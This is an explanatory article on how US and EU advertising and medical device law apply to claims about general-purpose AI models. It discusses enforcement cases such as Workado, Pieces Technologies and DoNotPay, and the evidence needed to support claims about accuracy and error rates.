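# Marketing claims as a way to govern general-purpose AI

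## How can rules about marketing govern an AI model?

Companies describe their AI products in advertisements, launch announcements, app-store listings and terms of service, and some of those descriptions have legal consequences. Advertising law prohibits a company from making claims about its product that are false or that it has no evidence for. Under medical device law and the European Union's AI Act, regulators use the seller's description to determine what the product is for, and therefore which duties the seller has. Most of these rules developed around products with one obvious use. AI labs now sell models that can draft a contract or comment on a photograph of a rash, and people ask them medical questions whether or not the seller invited them to.

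### The lab, the product and the deployer

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task and was not built for a single use. The AI Act defines it, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, as a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples.

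Most people use an AI model only through a product, such as a chatbot. The company that offers the product chooses its name, the data it can access and the wording on its sales page. A deployer is a business or public body that uses the product in its own work, such as a clinic whose staff draft letters with it. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash is not a deployer, because the AI Act's definition excludes personal use.

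One company can hold several of these positions. OpenAI, for example, trains the GPT models and also sells ChatGPT. But labs also let other firms build on their models, and those firms then write the marketing for their own products. In the EU, both the lab and the other firm can owe duties, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

There is disagreement over who should be responsible for a medical product of this kind. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. According to Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA expects the device manufacturer to evaluate the finished device rather than the underlying model. A lab could voluntarily give the FDA information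 about its model to keep on file. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals were lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible rather than their members, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools.

A deployer can also take on a maker's duties under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this happens when the deployer changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk, the Act's category with the strictest duties for permitted uses.

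Labs often support their claims with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. When a promise of accuracy fails, it is usually because the model hallucinates, meaning that it produces a false statement as fluently as a true one.

### Two jobs for a claim

Under advertising law, making a claim can itself be an offence. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and a claim can be deceptive if it would mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the purchase. The seller must also have evidence for a factual claim before making it, a requirement called substantiation. Vague praise, legally known as puffery, is allowed because no reasonable buyer treats it as fact.

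In medical device law, a seller's claims about a product help determine whether it counts as a device. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile quote the US definition in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an essay from the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard Law School's health law centre. The definition covers an article "intended for use in the diagnosis" of disease, or in its cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention. Whether a product qualifies therefore depends on its intended use, the purpose the seller objectively means it to serve, and the seller's own words are a main source of evidence about that purpose.

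The AI Act has a similar concept, intended purpose, which regulators take from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. A system can count as high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale, as is the case for many medical devices. Or it can serve a purpose on the Act's list, which covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains.

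Suppose a company advertises that its software finds pneumonia on chest X-rays. The company breaks advertising law if the software can't do this, but not if it can and the company has tests to prove it. Medical device law applies either way, because the company sells the software for diagnosis. Now suppose the company advertises an assistant that can help with almost anything. That claim is too vague to be false and names no medical purpose, so regulators have little basis for applying either law.

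The sanctions differ as well. An advertising order typically restricts what the seller can keep claiming, so the product can stay on sale with more modest claims. Device law regulates the product itself. The FDA can demand evidence before the first sale, and afterwards the maker must report injuries and run a quality system.

### The regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5. Many of its cases end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company's later conduct without a finding of guilt. The agency has narrowed its focus on AI since July 2025, when the White House told it in a plan to drop theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), the FTC has cut back enforcement aimed at what AI products can do, but still pursues companies that lie about their products' capabilities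 in marketing.

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. Congress has excluded several kinds of program from that definition, including those that encourage a healthy lifestyle without any link to disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists about 1,450 AI-enabled devices with marketing authorisation, none of which appeared to use generative AI. The first dates from 1995, and most are in radiology, cardiology and neurology. MedTech Dive also reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA took comments on its discussion paper until October 19, but the paper does not address which generative functions count as devices.

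State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, enforce state consumer protection statutes, many of which resemble Section 5. States also decide who may practise medicine. Law360 reported that courts have so far done little to settle whether a medical chatbot needs FDA approval or is a "wellness" product governed by state medical practice laws. State legislatures have also passed more than 200 statutes in 48 states, by Martin and Peile's count, though most are narrow. A presidential order of December 2025 authorised the Justice Department to challenge those it finds onerous.

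The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office and publishes guidelines on which systems are high-risk. These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Providers classify their own systems, and national market surveillance authorities check the classifications.

Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also oversees medical devices, including those that use AI. Its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* records a workshop the agency held in February 2026 on how broad an AI device's intended purpose may be.

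### One model, sold three ways

A lab could train one model and sell it under three descriptions. The software would be identical each time, and it would give much the same answer about a photograph of a mole.

The first description is of a general assistant, good for writing, coding and questions of every kind. Section 5 applies, as it does to anything on sale, but most of the advertising is puffery. The FTC proposed in July 2026 to treat a general expectation of accuracy as something a lab can betray, which would make Section 5 easier to apply here. The FDA has little basis for regulating the assistant. Lawyers at the firm Mintz argued in the National Law Review in March 2023 that there is no discernible intent to market a chatbot for a medical purpose unless the developer, or a company using the model in its product, promotes it as a source of medical advice. In the EU the lab has duties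 under the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025. Those duties depend on what the model can do, so a lab cannot escape them by rewording an advertisement. Whether the assistant also counts as high-risk depends on how regulators interpret a description that excludes no uses.

For the second version, the lab adds a health feature and a disclaimer stating that the product is not meant for some use. A real example is the health section of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. It connects to medical records and wellness apps and helps people understand test results or prepare for an appointment. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that it "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment."

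The announcement contains far more that can be examined under advertising law than the general assistant did. OpenAI stated that it had worked with more than 260 physicians, that it does not train its foundation models on these conversations, and that it tests the model with HealthBench, a benchmark that scores answers against criteria written by doctors. Each is a factual claim that OpenAI must be able to support.

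Device law is harder to apply because the feature, as OpenAI describes it, is not a device. Martin and Peile counter that the FDA may consider evidence of intent beyond the disclaimer, such as the product's design and the seller's knowledge of how customers actually use it. They also argue that a health chatbot without guardrails against diagnosis is effectively a device. Their argument is about what the FDA could do, and the agency has not adopted it.

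European device law has the same problem. It covers software with a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or support for decisions about therapy, according to DORDA's *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI*. The study *AI Robotics in Healthcare* identifies a particular problem with manufacturers who rely on disclaimers to label medically usable systems as non-medical. OpenAI kept its health section out of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom at launch, and gave no reason in the announcement. Around the same time, it introduced features for business customers that help clinicians make diagnoses, as Information Age reported in *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data*. Whether OpenAI described these related products as intended for diagnosis therefore depended on the buyer.

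In the third version, the lab sells an app that examines a photograph of a mole and tells the user whether it is skin cancer. Several rules apply to this app. In February 2015 the FTC acted against the sellers of two nearly identical phone apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, which rated the risk of melanoma from a user's photograph as low, medium or high. The FTC charged that the sellers lacked adequate evidence that the apps could do this. The seller of a far better model would also need adequate evidence. Two of the sellers settled, giving up $17,963 and $3,930 and agreeing not to claim that an app detects melanoma unless human clinical testing supports the claim.

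The app is also a medical device, because its stated purpose is diagnosis. The FDA's requirements depend on the risk class. Most AI-enabled devices so far have been moderate-risk, and their makers usually have to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. A high-risk device needs clinical evidence and full approval. In the EU, the app would fall under device law. If that law requires an outside assessment, the app would also be a high-risk AI system, with duties under the AI Act starting in August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. In Britain, the MHRA would regulate it.

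### What recommends the approach, and where it is weak

Lawyers and regulators are interested in these rules largely because the rules require no new statute. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, but Section 5 and the device definition are already in force, and neither depends on an agreed way to measure how capable or dangerous a model is. The FTC and other federal agencies declared in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". The statement dates from the previous administration, but its core principle, that lying about an AI product is still deception, has survived the change of administration.

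Europe has a new statute, the AI Act, but its high-risk duties start only in December 2027 for systems on the Act's list and in August 2028 for regulated products. EU consumer protection law applies in the meantime, because Article 2(9) of the Act leaves it untouched (consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*).

The main difficulty is that a seller who makes few claims may have few legal duties. Across the three versions, the model stayed the same, but the legal burden grew as the sales page claimed more. A lab can therefore reduce its duties through general-purpose positioning, which means presenting a product as broadly useful without naming the regulated uses people put it to. Many people may still use it for those purposes. When OpenAI launched its health section, it reported that over 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT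 about health and wellness. They were using the general assistant, the version with the fewest medical claims.

Tech Policy Press' *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* quotes medical researchers who warn that tools capable of so many tasks "seriously challenge the traditional intended use framework". The FDA's discussion paper also lists uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use among the risks of generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider who presents a system as good for everything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses would count as intending those uses.

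## When does a claim about an AI model break advertising law?

A company that names no medical use for its chatbot still tells customers how good the chatbot is, and Section 5 covers whatever it tells them. The FTC (1983) based its test for deception on decades of earlier cases and set it out in a policy statement that its lawyers still use.

Deception has three elements under that statement. The seller must have made a claim, left out information or engaged in a practice. That conduct must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what those consumers buy or do.

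### What consumers take from an advertisement

The FTC must work out what an advertisement claimed, but it does not need to find a customer who was fooled. An express claim states a fact outright, and its words settle its meaning. Readers infer an implied claim, so the FTC identifies it by looking at the whole document, which phrases appear next to each other, and the nature of the claim. The label on Listerine mouthwash carried the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line about colds and sore throats, and the FTC found that the pairing implied Listerine could prevent or cure colds. An AI lab could create a similar effect by printing its model's medical exam score beside a picture of a parent with a feverish child.

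Sellers can also mislead by leaving something out. Selling a product implies that it is fit for the purposes for which it is sold, and failing to disclose that it is unfit is a deceptive omission. It is hard to say what those purposes are for a general assistant, and the same difficulty affects the FTC's 2026 proposal on accuracy. Sellers have to disclose only what is needed to keep the rest of the message from misleading, not everything a customer might like to know.

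The reasonable-consumer standard protects sellers from liability for far-fetched readings of their claims. In a 1963 decision, the FTC said that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that a baker does not deceive them by using the name. A claim is deceptive, however, if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings, one true and one false, the seller is liable for the false one.

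Whether a claim is deceptive also depends on its audience. The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at terminally ill people by its effect on an ordinary member of that group, who may be especially susceptible to promises of a cure. It judges an advertisement aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know. An accuracy figure could therefore be acceptable in a presentation to a hospital's data scientists, who will ask how the company measured it, but deceptive in an app-store listing.

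Materiality is rarely hard to establish for health claims. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or concerns health, safety or a product's central characteristics. In one older case, a company sold a remedy for tiredness that worked only for the small minority of buyers whose tiredness came from iron deficiency, and the FTC held that this limitation was material. The FTC also counts effects on conduct other than buying, so a lab probably could not defend itself by pointing out that its chatbot is free. A person who stays at home because of the chatbot's advice has still made a decision about the product.

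### Headlines and fine print

Sellers often put a bold claim in large type and the qualification elsewhere. The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, which is what a reasonable consumer takes from the whole. It examines "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately," in the words of a court that the FTC quotes.

This approach follows from how people read advertisements. In one case, an expert witness testified that a consumer would typically spend a few seconds on the advertisements and focus on the headline. In another, the FTC agreed that very few people would read the fine-print disclaimer in a supermarket's advertisements. A seller who makes first contact through a deceptive claim may also have already broken the law by the time the buyer learns the truth from a disclaimer. Accurate terms of service therefore do not necessarily make up for a misleading launch video.

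Fine print can sometimes keep an advertisement from being misleading. The maker of Litton appliances advertised a survey of service technicians. The FTC accepted small type for a minor qualification about the brands those technicians serviced, but not for the disclosure that only agencies authorised by Litton had taken part, because that contradicted the headline's impression of who had answered. The FTC has also accepted a contest advertisement with a possibly misleading headline, because nobody could enter without reading the text that corrected it. A federal court overruled the FTC when the agency insisted that no added wording could stop the slogan "Instant Tax Refund" from being misleading.

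The effect of a qualification depends on whether people see it in time and whether it narrows the headline claim or contradicts it. If a lab announces "fewer hallucinations" and states just below, in type of similar size, that it tested short factual questions, readers know roughly what the claim covers. If that information appears only in the model's system card, the long technical report that labs publish alongside a release, few customers will see it. The warning under a chat window that the assistant can make mistakes is more visible, but it doesn't indicate how often or on which subjects.

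### Which lab claims are puffery?

The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, subjective claims about matters such as taste, or honest opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. An opinion becomes risky for the seller when the person giving it does not believe it, or when consumers reasonably take it as fact. The FTC usually treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, because people rely on experts.

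Context can make puffery deceptive. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that nobody takes such words literally. The FTC agreed that "miracle" need not mean a supernatural event, but found that the phrase made the grossly exaggerated claims around it more believable.

Labs have described their models as "PhD-level," which on its own is probably close to puffery. A doctorate certifies that someone has completed research in one subject, and there is no agreed way to test whether software has reached that level in general. But if a lab prints the phrase above a chart of scores on graduate science questions, or in an advertisement that shows someone asking about chest pain, readers could reasonably conclude that the model answers as reliably as a qualified expert. That claim can be tested, and the lab would need evidence for it.

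A benchmark score is a factual claim, because other people can repeat the test and check the number. What the score implies is harder to judge. A lab can accurately report its chatbot's score on a medical exam and still leave customers believing that the chatbot will be right just as often when they describe their own symptoms.

"Fewer hallucinations" is also a factual claim, but it omits what the lab compared the model with, usually its predecessor, and on which questions. If the error rate fell from 20% to 15% on questions about film actors, the claim would be literally true, but it would still mislead a reader who took it to cover drug interactions or who took "fewer" to mean "few." OpenAI's statement about the physicians who worked on its health features could also be true but misleading. The number of physicians is easy to verify, but some readers may infer that doctors have approved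 the answers.

Under its 1983 statement, the FTC looks closely before bringing a case over a product that is cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because a seller who disappoints customers will lose them anyway. Chatbots are cheap, many people use one every day, and users can tell whether a joke is funny or a spreadsheet formula works. But they usually cannot tell whether a reassuring answer about a headache is correct, so the risk of losing customers does much less to deter deceptive claims about medical reliability.

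### Evidence before the advertisement runs

A factual claim can be true and still break the law. In a policy statement on substantiation appended to a 1984 decision, the FTC reaffirmed that advertisers must have a "reasonable basis" for objective claims before publishing them. The reasoning is that stating a fact about a product implies having grounds for it, and customers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller was guessing. A company that guesses correctly has therefore still misled customers about its evidence.

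How much evidence a seller needs depends partly on the advertisement. If a company writes "tests prove" or "studies show," it must have at least the level of support it advertises. For example, the FTC says a claim that two out of three doctors recommend a pain reliever requires a reliable survey showing that result. Similarly, a lab that cites a benchmark needs the benchmark result and any further evidence its readers would reasonably think the result represents.

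For claims that mention no particular support, the FTC weighs six factors:

- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

For a chatbot that a lab promotes as a guide to symptoms, some of these factors conflict. A false claim could lead someone to ignore a heart attack, which is a reason to require strong evidence. But the FTC would also not want to make it impossibly expensive to advertise a true claim, which could help people who have no doctor to ask. Expense would be a weak excuse for a large lab, though, because a trial with about a thousand volunteers costs little compared with training a leading model. The FTC insisted on human clinical testing for the melanoma apps.

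The rule also covers implied claims. The FTC expects companies to identify the reasonable interpretations of their advertising and to have evidence for those as well, though companies rarely collect evidence for claims they did not realize they were making. The FTC may consider evidence gathered after a claim is made when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, how good the earlier evidence was, or how broad an order should be. A company cannot use this later evidence to meet the requirement that it have support before making the claim.

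The FTC uses non-public requests to ask individual companies for the evidence behind their claims, and it expects that these investigations will rarely become public before they end. The law can therefore require a lab to have a good study without requiring it to show customers the study.

### Workado and the 98% detector

The Workado case shows how a company can turn a genuine test result into a deceptive claim. Workado, an Arizona company formerly named Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI model had written a text and color-coded each sentence by how "robotic" it seemed. From September 2023 to August 2024, the company offered unlimited use for $49 a month. It claimed on its website that the tool was 98.3% accurate, that it could detect text from sources including ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that the developers had trained it on blog posts, Wikipedia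 entries and essays.

According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway built the model behind Workado's tool for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT, and used no text from blogs, Wikipedia, Claude, Bard or GPT-4. The 98.3% figure came from the students' tests on academic writing. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain language, but never tested whether the figure held for that kind of writing.

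The students had also tested that and published the results. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human-written and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5%. The model correctly identified 53.2% of the AI-written part.

These two figures, both far below the advertised 98%, are easy to confuse. The FTC's April 2025 press release described 53% as the tool's accuracy rate on general-purpose content, but in the FTC's complaint it is the share of AI-written text that the model caught. If a test contained 500 texts by people and 500 by AI models, and both of the students' figures applied to it, the model would catch 266 of the AI-written texts. To reach 745 correct answers in total, it would have to correctly identify 479 of the 500 human texts. It would seldom mistake human writing for AI writing, but it would miss nearly half of the AI-written texts. Those misses matter most to a marketer checking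 whether AI-written copy would pass as human, and the FTC called the tool barely better than a coin toss at that task.

The FTC charged only that Workado's accuracy claim was false or misleading, or was unsubstantiated when Workado made it. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the commissioners approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025. Truth in Advertising, a group that monitors deceptive marketing, noted that Workado did not have to pay any money.

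The FTC's order in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* allows the company to keep selling detectors, but it must have competent and reliable evidence whenever it makes or repeats a claim about how well they work. A similar condition would be demanding for an AI lab, because labs update their models often and a test of an earlier version may be weak evidence of how the current one performs.

The order also requires Workado to keep records of its tests. These include the steps it took to keep training data out of the test data, any differences in how it processed the two, and its reasons for thinking that the test data suits the product's expected uses. The last requirement addresses the main fault in the original claim, which was that Workado's test data covered the wrong kind of writing. Workado also had to email its subscribers about the settlement. The order normally lasts for 20 years.

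Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The FTC declined because, it wrote, the ban on unsupported claims already dealt with the conduct in the complaint. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described another safeguard, a duty to post a summary of the evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. The final order does not impose that duty, although one of its definitions still refers to it. Customers must therefore largely rely on the FTC to discover a breach.

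### Pieces Technologies and the one-in-100,000 claim

Anyone could see from the students' published results why Workado's number was wrong, but outsiders had no ready way to check the hallucination rate that Pieces Technologies advertised. The Dallas company sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' electronic records for doctors, nurses and case managers. A false statement in a summary could affect treatment, and the company made its low hallucination rate a selling point.

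Pieces Technologies (2023) announced in a press release that its software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 hospital patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%. The company guaranteed a low rate in its contracts, and its chief executive predicted that severe errors would fall below one in a million summaries.

By the time the Texas attorney general investigated, the hallucination rate Pieces Technologies advertised was a hundred times lower. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported two claims, a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same threshold.

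Attorney General Ken Paxton acted under Texas's own consumer protection statute and announced a settlement in September 2024. His office alleged that the metrics "were likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending the company patient data in real time.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately, and it accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release. Pieces argued that the agreement concerned only how it reported the rate and did not mention safety. It added that the industry has no common scale for classifying the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries, so the company had developed its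 own.

Pieces settled through an assurance of voluntary compliance, a promise to the state that carries no admission of guilt, and paid no penalty. According to The HIPAA Journal, the company must define any metric it advertises and explain how it calculated the result. It must also tell customers what kinds of data and models went into its products, what the products are for, and which limitations and misuses could harm patients. The agreement lasts five years, but the state can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

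No court ruled on whether the advertised rate was false, and the attorney general's office did not announce a rate of its own. The company's point about the missing scale is fair, but it is also a reason to define "severe" in the advertisement, because a hospital cannot interpret a rate of severe errors without knowing which errors the seller counts.

### How many summaries would someone have to check?

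Even with an agreed definition, very low error rates are hard to demonstrate. Suppose that each summary has the same probability p of containing a severe error, and that errors in different summaries are independent. The probability that n summaries contain no severe error at all is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For any number of clean summaries, one can work out the highest error rate that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. It is the solution of

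(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound is roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

A reviewer who checks 1,000 summaries and finds no errors can conclude only that the error rate is probably below three in 1,000. To support a claim of fewer than one severe error in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 and find none. If they found one, they would need to check about 474,000 in total, and if they found two, about 630,000. Supporting the rate that Pieces advertised in 2023, one in 1,000, would take only about 3,000 summaries with no severe errors.

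Published reviews can be far smaller than that. epocrates, a medical reference service, reported on a pilot in which reviewers gave detailed safety feedback on 100 AI-drafted summaries and judged none of them likely to cause severe harm. By the rule of three, the true rate of severe errors could still be about 3%, or 3,000 times the rate that Pieces advertised.

Pieces had generated enough summaries to check, and its total later passed 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare. But if a clinician needed five minutes to check each summary against the patient's record, 300,000 checks would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. Hospital staff do correct summaries as they use them, but their corrections don't include the errors they fail to notice, such as an invented allergy. A company could use a second AI model to pick out suspicious summaries for human review,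 but it would then have to show how many severe errors that model misses.

In practice, 300,000 summaries may be too few. A million summaries for 72,000 patients is about 14 per patient, and a mistake in one day's summary can easily reappear in the next, so 14 summaries of one patient provide less evidence than 14 summaries of different patients. If reviewers catch only 80% of severe errors, the required number rises to about 375,000. The unit also matters. If a company counted errors per sentence instead of per summary, and each summary had 20 sentences, 100,000 sentences would amount to only 5,000 summaries.

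Neither the FTC's substantiation statement nor the reported terms of the Texas settlement requires a 95% bound, so a company might satisfy a regulator with other kinds of evidence. The calculation is still useful to a hospital, which can ask a salesperson who quotes a tiny error rate how many outputs were checked.

### Exam scores and the people who use chatbots

Labs that want to show a model's medical ability usually report its scores on exams or written cases. Even accurate scores can be poor evidence for a claim about how well the model works for users, because an exam gives the model a complete description of the problem, while a user may leave out an important symptom.

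A randomised trial led by researchers at Oxford University (Bean et al., 2026) measured the difference. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them to identify what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Each participant used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or was in a control group that could consult any source.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of them, but participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases (summarised in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026). These participants also did no better than the control group.

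The trial has limits as a guide to current products. Its participants were acting out a scenario, so they may have been less thorough or less frightened than real patients. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing information. But a lab could not have predicted the participants' results from the models' scores, and an advertisement invites readers to make that same inference when it puts an exam score next to an offer of help with symptoms.

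Newer models can still respond poorly to a patient's first message. Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that open with a vague message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it," and reveal the danger later. In July 2026 they ran these cases on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model's first reply included self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. One patient was vomiting and later turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin. None of the three models began by asking that patient about chronic illness or regular medication.

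The researchers then added a short instruction telling the models to ask the most urgent questions first, and early self-care advice disappeared from all 12 conversations. The demonstration was small, with scripted patients and one run per case, so it cannot show how often real conversations go wrong. It does show that a few lines of instructions can change how the same model handles a patient. A company that builds a health app on another lab's model therefore cannot safely rely on the lab's test results, much as Workado could not rely on the students' results.

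Exam-style tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of emergencies. They had required it to choose one of four letters and forbidden it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much such conditions matter. On one asthma case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct letter in none of 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in ordinary prose.

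Prose did not always improve the models' recommendations. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the original study's 60 reference cases through six models. Rewriting the cases as ordinary messages with free-text answers lowered the share of acceptable recommendations from 81.8% to 78.7%. They also note that the 51.6% figure came from only four emergency cases, each in 16 variations. None of these tests involved human users, so they neither confirm nor contradict the Oxford trial.

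An unfavourable exam result would thus be weak proof that a lab's claim about its users is false. But under the substantiation rule, the FTC can bring a case without proving the claim false if the lab had no reasonable basis for it at the time of publication. A lab that advertises its score on a set of written cases needs a sound test of those cases. If it advertises that its chatbot helps people work out what is wrong with them, it needs evidence about people who used it.

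## Whom has the FTC acted against for AI claims?

The companies the FTC has charged over AI claims are mostly small, and none of them trains a leading general-purpose model. The agency announced its best-known group of cases, Operation AI Comply, in September 2024. According to Nextgov's *FTC takes action against 5 AI companies under new initiative* (2024), the five companies were DoNotPay, Rytr, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine. DoNotPay sold legal help and Rytr sold a writing tool. The other three promised people an income from online stores run partly by AI.

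The FTC has since brought more cases, and has withdrawn one of its orders from the original sweep.

| Company | Claim or product | What the FTC alleged | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | A "robot lawyer" | The company never tested whether it worked like a lawyer | $193,000; evidence required for future claims |
| Rytr | A tool that wrote customer reviews | Users could mass-produce false reviews | Ban on review-writing services, withdrawn in December 2025 |
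| Evolv | AI security scanners that could pick out weapons | False claims about the scanners | Ban on false claims; some schools could cancel contracts |
| FBA Machine | Guaranteed income from AI-powered online stores | The income never came | Ban on selling business opportunities; $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Workado | 98% accuracy at detecting AI-written text | Its evidence covered only academic writing | Evidence required for future claims; no payment |
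| Air AI | AI that would replace customer service staff and make buyers rich | False earnings and refund promises | Ban on selling business opportunities; $18 million judgment, $50,000 to be paid |
| Cox Media Group and two other firms | AI that chose advertising targets by listening to conversations | The service used no voice data | $930,000 in total; ban on false claims |

### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

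DoNotPay is the closest case to a general-purpose model sold for professional work, because its service ran partly on OpenAI's ChatGPT. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint* describes a subscription that cost $36 every two months and offered help with everything from passport photos to divorce settlements. DoNotPay called it "the world's first robot lawyer" and told customers they could sue anyone at the press of a button. It warned them against "iffy" letter templates, saying that legal matters require proper knowledge, and offered to write an "ironclad" letter instead. Its website also carried praise from the Los Angeles Times that came from a high-school student's opinion piece, published in a section of the paper's website where young people post their own work.

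DoNotPay's service was crude. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault had to describe the incident in a short phrase. If the customer then added a question, the chatbot answered with a note about editing profile settings. The customer received a half-page letter that repeated the phrase, demanded money and warned of a costly judgment. The company also advertised a tool that would check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. The tool could not do this, and several other advertised legal features were not available.

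The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service worked like a human lawyer. It also alleged that the company's staff had not checked the quality of most of the legal documents and advice, that it had no lawyers to do so, and that none of the underlying technology had been trained on a comprehensive and current body of law. The complaint's first count therefore rests on the substantiation rule. It alleges that the comparison with a human lawyer was false or that DoNotPay lacked the evidence when it made it, so the FTC did not need to work out how often the letters were wrong. The second count alleges that the claims about the website checker and the missing features were false.

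The State Bar of California had already tried to stop the advertising. It began investigating DoNotPay in November 2021 for practising law without a licence. Two months later the chief executive promised to drop the phrase "robot lawyer," but the company kept using it. In June 2023 DoNotPay told the bar that it had removed the phrase from its website and social media, but the FTC's exhibits show the phrase in app stores that November.

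The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order* requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence before it claims that any of its internet products performs a professional service like a professional in the field. The order covers legal services as well as others, such as medical, pharmaceutical and psychological ones. Qualified people must have produced the evidence objectively, using methods that the profession accepts as reliable. DoNotPay must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims for five years after it last makes them.

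DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It paid $193,000, about what 900 subscribers would pay in a year at the price in the complaint, and had to email people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order lasts at least 20 years and binds only DoNotPay, but it gives a fair idea of the evidence the FTC would expect from a lab that compared its chatbot with a doctor. A lab could try to argue that such a comparison is puffery. DoNotPay might have argued the same about "robot lawyer," but it settled, so no court decided the point.

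The two advocacy groups that later commented on the Workado order also asked for more requirements in the DoNotPay order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked for clear warnings that the legal advice might be inaccurate. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for audits before and after launch, and for independent evaluations from the developer of the AI system that DoNotPay used. The FTC (2025) rejected all of these requests in its replies, much as it later did with Workado. The order therefore imposed no requirements on OpenAI, whose model was part of the product.

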